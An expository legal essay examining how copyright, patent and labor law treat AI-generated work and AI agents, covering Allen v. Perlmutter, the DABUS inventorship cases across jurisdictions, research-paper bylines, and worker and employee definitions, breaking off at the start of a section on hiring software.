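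The Office was prepared to register what Allen had added if he disclaimed the part that Midjourney generated. Allen instead claimed the whole image, and after the Office refused to register it, he sued in Colorado in September 2024. In his complaint, as summarized in Law360's *Mealey's Copyright*, he compares his work to Jackson Pollock's and says he spent more than 100 hours on the image.

Allen argues that the law requires only slight creativity, and that his prompts exceeded this by specifying the scene, tone, use of color, composition and period style. He adds that artists have always been able to claim results they did not fully plan, citing a 1951 case about engravers who copied old paintings. The judges in that case remarked that a copyist whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the accidental variation as his own.

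The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats the 624 attempts as evidence against Allen. It argues that effort does not earn copyright, as the Supreme Court held in a 1991 case about a telephone directory, and that a person who controlled the result would not have needed so many attempts. Nothing in the record indicated that Midjourney took the first 623 prompts into account when it processed the last one. Allen could accept an image or reject it and try again. The government distinguishes this from the engraver's slip, which was at least the engraver's own.

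The government supports this with Midjourney's own warning to users that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. A prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears returned several bunnies with raised ears and one with an ear missing. Twelve images from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" showed twelve different pitchers. Allen may have written much better prompts than these, but he refused to disclose them, saying this could be like explaining a magic trick. His refusal hurts his case because he is asking a judge to find that his instructions determined the image without showing what they were.

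Allen's best argument is the comparison with photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde even though a machine had formed the image. The photographer had posed Wilde and chosen the costume, the background and the light. Allen says he made similar choices in words, and Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that he likened his use of AI to the use of a camera in an August 2025 filing.

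The US Copyright Office requires very little of photographers in practice. In an example from its manual, ten members of a camera club photograph the Washington Monument on the same afternoon, and the Office registers all ten pictures even though some are remarkably similar. *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Authors Alliance, a group that represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, illustrates the example with an AI-generated picture of the photographers, which nobody can copyright. It is hard to see why pressing a camera button once should earn copyright when 624 attempts at an AI-generated picture do not.

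The government responds that photographers own only what comes from their own decisions. Courts have refused to protect the pose of a passing father and daughter, or the church behind them, when the photographer had arranged neither. When members of a camera club photograph the same monument, each owns a narrow right in an angle, a framing and a moment, and can't stop anyone else from photographing it. A photographer who moves can see how the picture changes before pressing the button, but Allen could not see how changing a word in his prompt would change the image before generating it.

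This distinction is persuasive for Midjourney as it worked in 2022, but Allen still has a fair complaint. In the commission cases, the sculptor or programmer was the author if the client was not. If Allen did not author the underlying image, it has no author and anyone may copy it. That may be the right outcome for the public, which loses nothing by it, but the courts in the commission cases did not have to consider that possibility.

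The ruling may also be narrower than people following the case hope. Judge William Martinez must interpret the word "author" himself, but on questions of fact he only checks whether the Office had substantial evidence. He could uphold the refusal on this record without deciding whether someone who discloses their prompts could register a work. If Allen wins, the court would normally send the application back to the Office. The government has also noted that the case does not concern the systems released since early 2025, which let a user revise one image step by step in plain English. A user who has the system move a lamp and then darken a window has a much better claim than Allen to have decided how the picture looks.

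Martinez had not ruled by May 28, 2026, when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as pending. The Office continues to register works that contain AI material, with that material excluded from the claim. It had registered hundreds of such works by January 2025 and thousands by January 2026.

### A novel from one sentence

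A teacher tells an AI agent, "Write me a detective novel set in a Norwegian lighthouse." The agent researches lighthouses, plans the murder plot, drafts thirty chapters, then critiques and revises the draft. By morning she has a 90,000-word book.

Under the Office's approach, she has no copyright in the text. Her sentence supplied an idea, and the agent chose every word that expresses it. In its 2023 guidance, the Office used the example of a user who asks for a poem about copyright in the style of Shakespeare. The system decides the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line. Her case is far weaker than Allen's. The agent may have prompted itself and its helper programs a thousand times overnight, but she wrote none of those prompts and saw none of the drafts.

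If she puts the novel on sale, a stranger can copy it and sell it for less, and she can't sue for infringement. She could require her customers to agree not to copy it, but that agreement would not bind a stranger who never bought from her.

She has a stronger claim if she contributes writing of her own. If she rewrites the last chapter, she owns her version of it. If she had given the agent a forty-page outline with scenes, characters and stretches of dialogue, she would own the parts of it that remain recognizable in the novel, like the drawing in the Office's second test. Asking for ten novels and publishing the best one would probably add nothing to her claim. Allen's own lawyers conceded that choosing something may not make it yours, giving the example of a shell picked from a beach.

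She would have to disclose the agent's part to register the novel, and a registration that knowingly hides it can fail in court. But the Office has no reliable way to recognize AI prose, and a novel by an unknown teacher will attract less press than a prize at a state fair. Most false claims will come to light only if someone copies the book, the applicant sues, and the defendant's lawyers ask how the applicant wrote it, so the requirement depends heavily on applicants' honesty.

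The answer would be the same if a publisher's employee had typed the sentence at work, because a work made for hire also needs a human creator. Under the Writers Guild agreement, a screenwriter whose AI agent drafts a script with the studio's consent still earns the full fee, even if the studio ends up with little or no copyright in the script.

### The British rule

In Britain, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 provides that a computer-generated work's author is the person "by whom the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work are undertaken". The Act defines such a work as one that a computer generates in circumstances where there is no human author. It attributes the work to somebody, much as American law attributes an employee's drawing to the employer, and does not make the computer a person.

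The protection is weaker than usual. It lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, because there is no author's life to base the term on. Nobody has the right to be named as the author or to object to distortions of the work. Ireland, New Zealand and Hong Kong have similar rules.

Section 9(3) probably gives the teacher copyright in the lighthouse novel, but it isn't obvious that she made the "necessary" arrangements. She typed a sentence and paid for a subscription. The company that trained the model and built the agent arranged much more, though it knew nothing about this book. The main decision on the section, *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), concerned the images that a computer pool game displayed during play. The judge held that the person who designed and programmed the game had made the arrangements, and that the player had contributed nothing artistic.

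By that reasoning the developer might own the novel. The teacher has the stronger claim, though, because the game's designer drew the table and balls that appeared in each image, whereas the agent's developer supplied nothing specific to this story. Most AI companies avoid the dispute by giving users any rights that exist in the output. Such a contract settles ownership between the company and the user, but if a third party copies the novel, a judge still has to identify the author.

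British law protects a literary work only if it is original, which judges now take to mean that it is the author's own intellectual creation. A computer-generated work, which by definition has no human author, seems unable to pass this test. If so, section 9(3) names an author for works that copyright does not protect. Parliament wrote the section when originality required little more than skill and labor, and no appeal court has reconciled it with the newer test.

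In its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* consultation of December 2024, the British government proposed abolishing the protection unless respondents showed that it did some good. The government doubted that anyone relied on the section, and noted that AI companies thrive in countries without such a rule. AI-assisted works with a human author would keep ordinary copyright. Abolition would bring Britain close to the American position. The teacher would lose her 50 years of protection, and British judges would face the question in Allen's case, because every claimant would have to show enough human authorship.

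A court can also recognize copyright in AI-generated work without any special rule. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man was the author of a portrait he had generated with Stable Diffusion, because his choice of prompts and settings reflected his own aesthetic judgment. The US Copyright Office considers much the same facts insufficient.

### Who signs a research paper

Authorship in science concerns credit and responsibility more than ownership. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper with its AI model Claude as the author. The paper settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* by Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal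 version passed computer proof checkers.

OpenAI signs its AI-generated papers as a company. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) compares these practices and reports that about half of new mathematics papers now disclose some contribution from AI.

Copyright has little bearing on this dispute. Nobody can own a theorem or the idea of a proof, so copyright in a mathematics paper covers only the way it is written. If Claude wrote all five pages by itself, then under *Thaler* they have no copyright in the United States and anyone may reprint them, with very little loss to Anthropic.

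Responsibility is the larger problem. Most medical journals follow the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which require an author to have contributed substantially, to have approved the final version and to answer for the work's accuracy and integrity. The committee concluded in 2023 that chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot take that responsibility. Claude's contribution to its paper is about as substantial as any mathematician's could be, but it can't answer for the paper in the way the committee means because it has no career or university post to lose.

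A machine-checked proof weakens this objection, because readers no longer have to trust the author that the proof is correct. They still need someone to answer for the rest of the paper, for instance if it uses an earlier mathematician's lemma without credit. When OpenAI signs as a company, readers can hold the company responsible, but the byline does not show which employees checked the work, or whether any did.

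A rule that reserves credit for humans also has a drawback. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they described its main ideas as "entirely generated by AI" and said they had verified, simplified and clarified them. All three signed the paper and can answer for it, but a reader who looked only at the byline would credit them with ideas they say were not theirs.

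A fairer byline would separate two things the word "author" combines: responsibility for the work and the origin of its ideas. The humans or the company would sign as the responsible party, with a prominent statement that the ideas came from a model. Khanna, Putterman and Song did nearly this. Copyright applicants already do something similar when they list what a human made and disclaim the rest.

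## Inventors in patent law

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application date. In return, the owner must publish how the invention works. Unlike copyright, a patent applies even to someone who independently creates the same thing. The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", but since 2011 the Patent Act has defined "inventor" as the individual, or the individuals together, "who invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention".

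Under this definition, an inventor must be an individual and must have done the inventing. If an AI agent finds a new compound on its own, the compound has no inventor, because the agent is not an individual and the agent's owners did not do the inventing.

### Thaler v. Vidal

Stephen Thaler, who lost the copyright case over his machine's picture, tested the definition in July 2019 by filing two US patent applications that named an AI system called DABUS as the only inventor. The applications were for a container and a type of light beacon. The Act requires inventors to swear that they believe they are the original inventor, so Thaler submitted a statement on DABUS's behalf. He also filed a document that purported to transfer DABUS's rights to him.

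The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused the applications, and Thaler appealed to the Federal Circuit, which hears almost all US patent appeals. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), Judge Leonard Stark held that an inventor must be a human being. He relied on the Supreme Court's reading of "individual" in *Mohamad*, the torture case. The Patent Act also refers to an inventor as "himself or herself" and never as "itself".

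Thaler pointed to another section, under which "whoever" invents something may obtain a patent. "Whoever" usually includes companies. Stark replied that the same section makes patents subject to the Act's other conditions, including the definition of an inventor. Thaler also cited a rule that how an invention is made does not affect whether it can be patented. Stark read that rule as being about whether an invention is obvious, not who can be an inventor.

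Stark's reasoning is firmer than the reasoning in the copyright case because he had a definition to apply. Congress could also change the result more easily, by amending one sentence. Stark did not decide whether a person who invents something with AI's help can patent it. He also did not examine whether DABUS worked alone, since the USPTO had not disputed Thaler's account.

### The same inventions in other countries

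The British Patents Act 1977 defines an inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, without using the word "individual". In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin held for a unanimous UK Supreme Court that only a natural person can be an inventor. The Act allows a patent to go to the inventor, or to someone whose right derives from the inventor, "and to no other person". An applicant must also identify "the person or persons" believed to be the inventor.

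Thaler also argued that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS. He compared this to accession, the doctrine under which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. Kitchin rejected the comparison because an invention is not a physical thing.

Kitchin added that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool. At the hearing, Kitchin had asked why Thaler did not do so, and Ryan Abbott, one of Thaler's lawyers, had answered that it would be dishonest, according to Managing IP's *UK Supreme Court wrestles with inventorship at DABUS showdown*.

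Two days after the ruling, Thaler named himself as inventor on a related application, stating in an attached note that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), Michael Tappin, sitting as a deputy judge of the High Court of Justice, called Thaler's claim to be the inventor "obviously defective". Tappin accepted that an applicant who did not mention the AI would have met no objection, and suggested that lawmakers might consider requiring disclosure.

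German and Swiss courts were more generous to Thaler. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in June 2024 that a machine cannot be an inventor, but it let Thaler name himself as the person who had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The court did not treat the kind and intensity of the human contribution as decisive. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court accepted Thaler as the inventor in June 2025 because he had helped provide DABUS's data and training, accepted its finished solutions, and recognized them as an invention.

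The European Patent Office (EPO), which grants patents for most of Europe, agrees that a person who made a causal contribution to something AI produced can be its inventor. It still refused Thaler's application in February 2026. The EPO Board of Appeal found in *T 0528/25* (2026) that his form named him while his note credited his AI system, DABUS, so it could not tell whom he meant as the inventor.

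| Place | Can DABUS be the inventor? | Can Thaler, if he says DABUS generated the invention? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No (2022) | Undecided |
| Britain | No (2023) | Not in the words he used (2025) |
| European Patent Office | No (2021) | In principle, but not in the words he used (2026) |
| Germany | No (2024) | Yes (2024) |
| Switzerland | No (2025) | Yes (2025) |
| Japan | No (2025, final in 2026) | Undecided |
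| Australia | No (2022) | Undecided |
| South Africa | Patent granted (2021) | Undecided |

South Africa's grant is weak evidence for Thaler's position because its patent office does not examine claims about who invented something. The IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) calls the significance of the grant "overblown". In Australia, a single judge accepted DABUS as an inventor, but the full Federal Court overturned the ruling. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's last appeal on March 4, 2026, according to the Japanese software law center SOFTIC.

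Apart from South Africa, these jurisdictions now agree that a machine cannot be an inventor, but they differ on how much a human must contribute to be one.

### Conception and the 2025 guidance

American courts decide who invented something by asking who conceived it. Conception is the formation in the inventor's mind of a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A goal or a research plan is not enough. For a new compound, the inventor generally has to know its structure and a way to make it.

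Testing someone else's idea does not count as conception. In a 1994 case about the AIDS drug AZT, scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome had thought of using AZT against HIV, and government scientists ran the tests that showed it might work. The Federal Circuit held that, for most of the patents, the company's scientists had conceived the invention before those tests. By the same reasoning, a chemist who only tests a compound that an AI agent proposed has not conceived it.

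The USPTO first issued guidance on AI-assisted inventions in February 2024. It used a three-part test for joint inventors from a 1998 case, *Pannu v. Iolab*, to determine whether a human had contributed significantly to the invention. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew the earlier guidance in November 2025. It states that the *Pannu* test determines whether multiple people qualify as joint inventors, so it does not apply when one person works with an AI system.

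The new guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases. An AI system may "provide services and generate ideas", but the inventor is the human who conceived the invention. If only one person was involved, that person must meet the ordinary test of conception, and if several people were involved, the *Pannu* test applies among them. The same rules cover patents on designs and new plant varieties.

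For someone working alone with AI, the USPTO's 2025 guidance is formally stricter than its 2024 guidance. It requires that person to have conceived the whole invention, while a significant contribution was enough in 2024. In practice the new test is probably more lenient, because the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors and now treats ideas from software as help that any inventor may use. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) say that the guidance changes the emphasis but not the case law, and that it encourages examiners to be more flexible.

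The guidance does not settle whether a person can conceive an invention by reading about it in an AI system's output. Its test is whether someone had the invention so clearly in mind that only ordinary skill was needed to make it. A chemist who has read the structure and the recipe in an agent's report passes that test if it is taken literally. The 2024 guidance had discouraged this reading by stating that merely recognizing an AI output as an invention did not necessarily make someone an inventor. When the USPTO withdrew the 2024 guidance, it did not replace that passage.

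The literal reading is probably wrong. Conception requires an idea to form in the inventor's mind, and courts do not treat a person who learned of an invention from someone else as its inventor. But this second rule exists partly to protect the real inventor, and here no such person exists. The guidance does not bind judges, who had not ruled on its approach by mid-November 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), which summarized an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody.

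### A compound that nobody conceived

Suppose a small drug company asks an AI agent to find a compound that blocks a protein involved in kidney disease. Over a month, the agent reads the literature, designs thousands of molecules, and has laboratory robots make and test sixty of them. It reports one that works and explains how to make it. The company's chief chemist set the goal and approved the budget, and she first sees the molecule in the report. Under US law, she probably has not conceived the molecule, because she contributed only a goal.

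The company could leave the compound unpatented and publish its structure, which would normally stop anyone else from patenting the compound itself. It would then have to pay for clinical trials, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, knowing that rivals could copy the drug. It would have some protection, because US regulators do not accept applications for generic copies of a drug with a new active ingredient until five years after approving it, but that may not be long enough to recover the cost.

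**Keeping it secret.** Secrecy works for a catalyst that never leaves the factory. It cannot protect a drug on the market, because the label has to name the active ingredient, or a lamp that an agent designed, because any buyer can see its shape. Trade secret law also allows rivals to find the same thing independently, perhaps by giving a similar agent the same goal. If a rival's chemist conceives the compound, the rival could patent it and sue the company, which would have a defense only if it had already been using the compound commercially for at least a year. Nixon Peabody adds that using public AI tools can weaken a claim to secrecy and leave records that an opponent can demand in court.

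If the application names the chemist as the inventor, the USPTO would probably accept her name without question. She would have to sign a declaration that she believes she is the original inventor, and knowingly making a false declaration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. If she believes that directing the agent made her the inventor, she has committed no crime, but the patent may still be invalid.

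The danger comes when the company sues a competitor for copying the drug. The defendant's lawyers can demand the agent's logs, which may show exactly when the molecule first appeared and what the chemist typed beforehand. Few older inventorship disputes had such good evidence. Many patents never reach court, but generic drug makers have a strong incentive to challenge the patent on a successful drug.

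A 2026 ruling makes mistakes in naming inventors riskier for patent owners. Fortress Iron, which sells railings, had left two co-inventors, Lin and Huang, off its patents. The company found Lin and added him but could not find Huang, according to the law firm Saul Ewing's *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties Underscores Limits of Section 256 Relief*. The statute allows a court to correct the list of inventors only after notice and a hearing for everyone concerned. The Federal Circuit therefore held on April 2 that the list could not be corrected and the patents were invalid. Fortress Iron asked the court to reconsider in its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026).

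The drug company would be worse off than Fortress Iron, because it has no missing human to look for. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) describes a related problem, in which many people worked on an AI-assisted project but the records do not show which of them conceived the invention. Calling the agent a joint inventor would not help either. The law firm Volpe Koenig points out that the patent would be invalid, because a patent must name every inventor and cannot name a machine.

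Nixon Peabody also warns that a single claim without a human inventor could be a "poison pill" that invalidates the whole patent. A patent's claims are the numbered statements of what it covers, and a chemist may have conceived some of them and an agent others. The warning may go too far, because Fortress Iron's patents omitted a real person from the list of inventors, whereas a list that omits an agent is arguably complete. A judge could cancel the claim that no human conceived and keep the others. Until one does, Atamewan (2026) reasonably argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that buyers should treat doubt about who invented something as a separate risk when they price a patent.

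The company could file in Germany, where the chemist might qualify as the inventor even if she says that she prompted an agent to generate the compound. The USPTO lets a US application claim the earlier filing date of a foreign application if both name the same human inventor. She would still have to meet the US test of conception, and her statement in the German application would be evidence that she had not.

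She would be safer doing some of the inventing herself. If she works out how to redesign the molecule so that the body absorbs it better, she can patent the new version. That patent may not cover the agent's original compound, which a rival could still sell. Nixon Peabody suggests giving AI tools specific instructions, such as to search certain patients' genetic data for genes that meet stated conditions, instead of asking for any possible treatment. This helps only if the instructions already contain the inventive idea.

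### A separate category for AI inventions

A legislature could remove the need to identify a human inventor by creating a separate right for inventions that no human conceived. The right might belong to whoever arranged the work, as under the British copyright rule on computer-generated works, and might last for less than the 20-year patent term. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court (2025) treated AI inventions as a matter for legislative policy, and lawyers at Linklaters wrote in Conventus Law that Britain may need legislation if it wants such inventions to be patentable.

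Thaler argues that protection encourages innovation and disclosure. Stark dismissed this as speculative, but the argument is a serious one in the case of drugs. The agent may have found the kidney compound cheaply, but somebody still has to pay for the trials, which cost the same whether a human or a machine thought of the molecule. A separate right would also reward applicants for being open about an agent's role. At present, an applicant who admits that an agent did the work may lose the patent, while one who says nothing will probably get it.

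But such a right could mostly benefit whoever had the most computing power. A company could claim thousands of molecules it never intended to develop, and human researchers would have to work around them. Ownership would also be hard to settle, especially for the output of open systems that anyone can run. A reward is less necessary, too, if finding the compound took a month of computing that any competitor could have done, and the compound may then be too obvious to patent.

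These objections are strongest for things that are cheap to find and cheap to sell, such as the lamp. They are weaker for a drug, where the expense comes after the discovery. Legislators could therefore leave patent law unchanged and lengthen the period in which regulators refuse to approve generic copies of a new drug. The company would earn that protection by completing the trials, and nobody would need to decide who or what had thought of the molecule.

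## Employees and workers in labor law

Labor statutes give rights such as a minimum wage, paid holidays and union representation to "employees" or "workers", depending on the country and the statute. No AI agent fits any of the main definitions of these terms, so AI agents have no labor rights. Their exclusion matters mostly to people, because a firm that replaces some of its employees with AI agents can avoid duties to those who remain.

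### The main definitions

The US Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which sets the federal minimum wage and overtime rules, defines an employee as "any individual employed by an employer" (U.S. Code, *Title 29—Labor*). It defines "employ" much more broadly, to include "to suffer or permit to work". Under a federal regulation that borrows this definition, eCFR's *Counting employees for determining coverage*, an employer can employ someone merely by knowing that they are working for it. A firm that has an AI agent handle its invoices permits the agent to work, but the agent is not an "individual", which the Supreme Court read in *Mohamad* as ordinarily meaning a human being.

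The National Labor Relations Act, which protects union activity at most private companies, defines "employee" circularly. In the U.S. Code, the term "shall include any employee", with exceptions such as farm laborers and independent contractors. In a 1995 opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Supreme Court relied on a dictionary definition of an employee as a "person who works for another in return for financial or other compensation". An AI agent is not a person, and it receives no compensation, since any subscription fee goes to the company that sells it.

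California and several other states use the "ABC test" to tell employees from independent contractors. In California, a person who provides labor or services for pay is an employee unless the hirer proves three things:

- **A.** The person is free from the hirer's control and direction, under the contract and in fact.
- **B.** The work is outside the usual course of the hirer's business.
- **C.** The person customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

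Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to sell to customers by chat, and a judge ignores the word "person". The agent follows the retailer's instructions, makes the sales that are the retailer's whole business, and has no business of its own, so the retailer could prove none of the three points. By function, the agent looks more like an employee than many human freelancers do, and only the words "person" and "pay" exclude it from the definition.

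British law has a category between employees and the fully self-employed. Section 230 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 defines a "worker" as an individual with a contract of employment, or with any other contract to "do or perform personally any work or services" for someone who is not their client or customer. Workers get the minimum wage and paid holidays, but only employees can claim unfair dismissal.

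The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects any "individual" who performs platform work, meaning work found through apps and websites. Member states had to write it into national law by December 2, 2026. If the facts point to control and direction by the platform, the law presumes that the individual is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted the first treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026). The treaty, *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (ILO, 2026), defines a digital platform worker as "a person employed or engaged to work" for pay in a service that a platform organizes or facilitates, "regardless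 of their classification of status in employment", so it also covers the self-employed.

The Convention binds only states that ratify it and takes effect twelve months after the second ratification, so it cannot be in force before June 2027. The ILO also planned a Recommendation with more detailed guidance but ran out of time to finish it, according to RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes the solidarity economy.

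The Convention uses "legal person" and "natural person" in its definition of a platform, but only "person" in its definition of a worker. A lawyer could argue that this leaves the second definition open to non-humans, but that reading is very hard to defend because the Convention also gives workers protection from harassment and a right to walk away from danger to their "life or health". Defining a worker as a "natural person" would still have been safer. The definition of a platform also requires "work performed by persons", so a website that sells only the services of AI agents falls outside the Convention.

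| Text | Whom it covers | What keeps an AI agent out |
|---|---|---|
| US Fair Labor Standards Act | "any individual employed by an employer" | "individual" |
| US National Labor Relations Act | "any employee", which the Supreme Court reads as a person who works for pay | "person" and pay |
| ABC test (California) | A person who provides labor for pay, unless the hirer proves A, B and C | "person" and pay |
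| UK Employment Rights Act | An individual who undertakes to work "personally" | "individual" |
| EU Platform Work Directive | An individual who performs platform work | "individual" |
| ILO Convention No. 193 | "a person employed or engaged to work" through a platform | "person", read in context |

Excluding AI agents from the definition of "employee" sometimes protects people. If thirty clerks vote on whether to form a union, their employer cannot register its five hundred AI agents as employees to outvote them.

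Giving work to an AI agent can change a human worker's legal status. The National Labor Relations Act denies union rights to supervisors, whom it defines as individuals with authority to assign, discipline or dismiss others using "independent judgment". Suppose an AI agent takes over deciding who works where on a warehouse shift, and the head of the shift now only reads out its list. If she has no other such authority, she is no longer a supervisor and may join the union. The agent is not a supervisor either, because it is not an individual.

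### A firm that goes from 55 people to 47

Many duties apply only to employers above a certain size. The US Family and Medical Leave Act, for example, applies to private employers with 50 or more employees. It entitles eligible employees to up to twelve workweeks of leave, such as after a birth or during a serious illness, and to their jobs afterward. The leave is unpaid, according to eCFR's *The Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993*.

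A hypothetical insurance firm with 55 employees in one office replaces eight claims clerks with AI agents. After the clerks' last day, June 26, 2026, the firm has 47 employees.

The federal counting rule seems to protect those 47. An employer is covered if it had at least 50 people on its payroll in 20 or more workweeks of the current or preceding calendar year. By June 26, the firm had more than 50 people on its payroll in 25 full weeks of 2026, so it remains covered until January 1, 2028.

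But a second rule makes this coverage nearly useless. The employee must also work at a site with at least 50 of the firm's employees within 75 miles, and the regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, applies this test on the day the employee gives notice of needing leave. Suppose two accountants are expecting babies in October. One tells the firm on June 15, when it has 55 employees, and keeps her right to twelve weeks of leave even though the number then falls. The other tells the firm on July 6, when it has fewer than 50, and has no right to leave under the federal statute. The firm will remain a covered employer for almost eighteen more months, but it can refuse every new request during that time. Some states have their own leave laws, which may help the second accountant.

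Other thresholds respond more slowly. Under the Affordable Care Act, employers that averaged at least 50 full-time employees in the previous year must offer health insurance or risk a penalty. If everyone at the firm works full time, its average for 2026 is 51, so the duty lasts through the end of 2027. Federal laws against discrimination at work have lower thresholds: 15 employees for race, sex and disability, and 20 for age.

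All of these rules count people, regardless of how much work they do. Under the family leave rule, part-time staff count in full, as do people on leave whom the firm expects back. The firm could return to 50 employees by hiring three receptionists for one day a week each, as long as it kept them on the payroll. The agents do the work of eight full-time clerks but add nothing to the count.

One defense of this result is that Congress exempted small employers because they struggle to cover for absent employees, and a firm with 47 people has fewer to share the work than it had with 55. This defense is weaker if the agents can do the absent accountant's work, which is presumably why the firm bought them. The firm also has the same customers and revenue as before.

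Counting agents as employees would not work, because there is no natural unit to count. One subscription may run a single copy in the morning and four hundred in the afternoon. A revenue threshold would work better, and the Fair Labor Standards Act already has one, covering most businesses only if their annual sales reach $500,000. Replacing clerks with software would not take a firm below such a threshold, though the threshold would also cover a busy fuel station with six staff and thin margins. A smaller change would be to let employees qualify for leave as long as their employer remains covered. The second accountant would then have her twelve weeks of leave, and the firm would have until 2028 to adjust.

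### Whether sending an AI agent is substitution

In Britain, disputes about who is a worker often depend on the meaning of "personally". Someone who may freely send another person to do the job has not promised to do it personally, and so is not a worker. The UK Supreme Court's *Pimlico Plumbers Ltd and another v Smith* (2018) and its later ruling on Deliveroo riders illustrate when a right to send a substitute rules out worker status.

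Mr. Smith worked for Pimlico Plumbers in London from 2005 to 2011. His contract called him an independent contractor, but he had to wear the company's uniform, carry its identity card and make himself available for 40 hours a week. If a better-paid job came up, he could pass the first one to another Pimlico plumber. Lord Wilson, with the agreement of the other justices, held that Smith was nevertheless a worker. His substitute had to come from the company's own plumbers, who were under the same heavy obligations. Wilson contrasted this with a client who does not care who the substitute is as long as the job gets done.

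The food delivery company Deliveroo let riders in north London send almost anyone in their place, and it did not check whom they sent. WageIndicator's *November 2023* notes that riders could do so even after accepting an order. The Central Arbitration Committee, which rules on union recognition, found that the riders were not workers under the *Meaning of worker and related expressions* section of British trade union law, which requires a worker to do the work personally. The riders' union then relied on the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that the right to send a substitute was on its face "totally inconsistent" with an employment relationship. It also gave weight to the riders' freedom to ignore orders and to ride for competitors.

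These cases all concern human substitutes. The Court of Appeal's summary of the principles in *Pimlico Plumbers Ltd and Another v Smith* refers to a right to substitute "another person". On a literal reading of that phrase, handing a job to an AI agent is never substitution, because the agent is not a person.

Suppose a British translator takes regular work from an agency. If she is a worker, the agency owes her at least the minimum wage and 5.6 weeks of paid holiday a year. If she has an AI agent draft each translation and then corrects it line by line, she is still working personally. Some of Pimlico's plumbers brought an apprentice or a mate, and Smith could call in a specialist for work he lacked the skills to do. Wilson held that "assistance in performance is not the substitution of performance", because the plumber went on doing the basic work. An agent's drafting is assistance in the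 same sense when the translator remains responsible for the text, though a judge might hesitate if she rarely made corrections.

The literal reading gives the wrong answer if the agent does everything. If her contract lets the agent collect, translate and deliver each document while she sleeps, no other person has replaced her, but she has not done the work personally either. The statute requires a promise of personal work. It does not mention substitution, and a right to substitute is only evidence about that promise. Wilson also cited an older authority that a servant must do at least part of the work. A judge should therefore treat an unlimited right to pass whole jobs to software like an unlimited right to pass them to a cousin. The agent is legally her tool, which makes her responsible for the translation, just as she would be responsible for her cousin's, but doesn't show that she did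 the translating.

This conclusion gives companies an easy way to avoid paying for holidays. An agency could write into every contract that translators may use AI agents for the whole job. The barrister Michael Ford complained about the older version of this problem in *Pimlico Plumbers Cutting the Gordian Knot of Substitution Clauses* (2018), observing that the claimants whom substitution clauses defeated had always done some of the work themselves. A translator who translates every word herself could likewise lose her rights because of an option she never used.

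Judges can limit the damage by examining whether the clause is genuine, as the committee did in the Deliveroo case. If the agency also forbids translators to upload its clients' documents to AI tools, they can't use the option in practice, and a tribunal should ignore it. An outright ban on AI helps the translator because it shows that the client cares who does the work. If the agency allows only its own in-house agent, she can compare herself to Smith, whose substitutes also had to come from the company.

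According to LITRG's *Employment law status*, there are proposals in Britain to merge employee and worker status into one, but there is no timetable. A merger would not solve the translator's problem if the new definition still required personal work.

The ILO Convention does not require workers to do the work personally. Someone who is "engaged to work" through a platform is covered even with an unlimited right to send a substitute, so both the translator and the Deliveroo riders would qualify. But the definition may also cover a man who opens two hundred accounts on a freelancing site and has an AI agent run each one. If the platform closed them, he could ask for a written explanation and a review. The Convention lets a state exclude "limited categories" of workers where substantial problems arise, after consulting unions and employers. Account owners who do no work themselves would be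 sensible to exclude.

### Hiring software and the employer's "agent"

US discrimination law defines "employer" to include the employer's agents. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination based on race, sex and other grounds, applies to a person with fifteen or more employees "and any agent of such a person". *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether a company that supplies hiring software can be such an agent.

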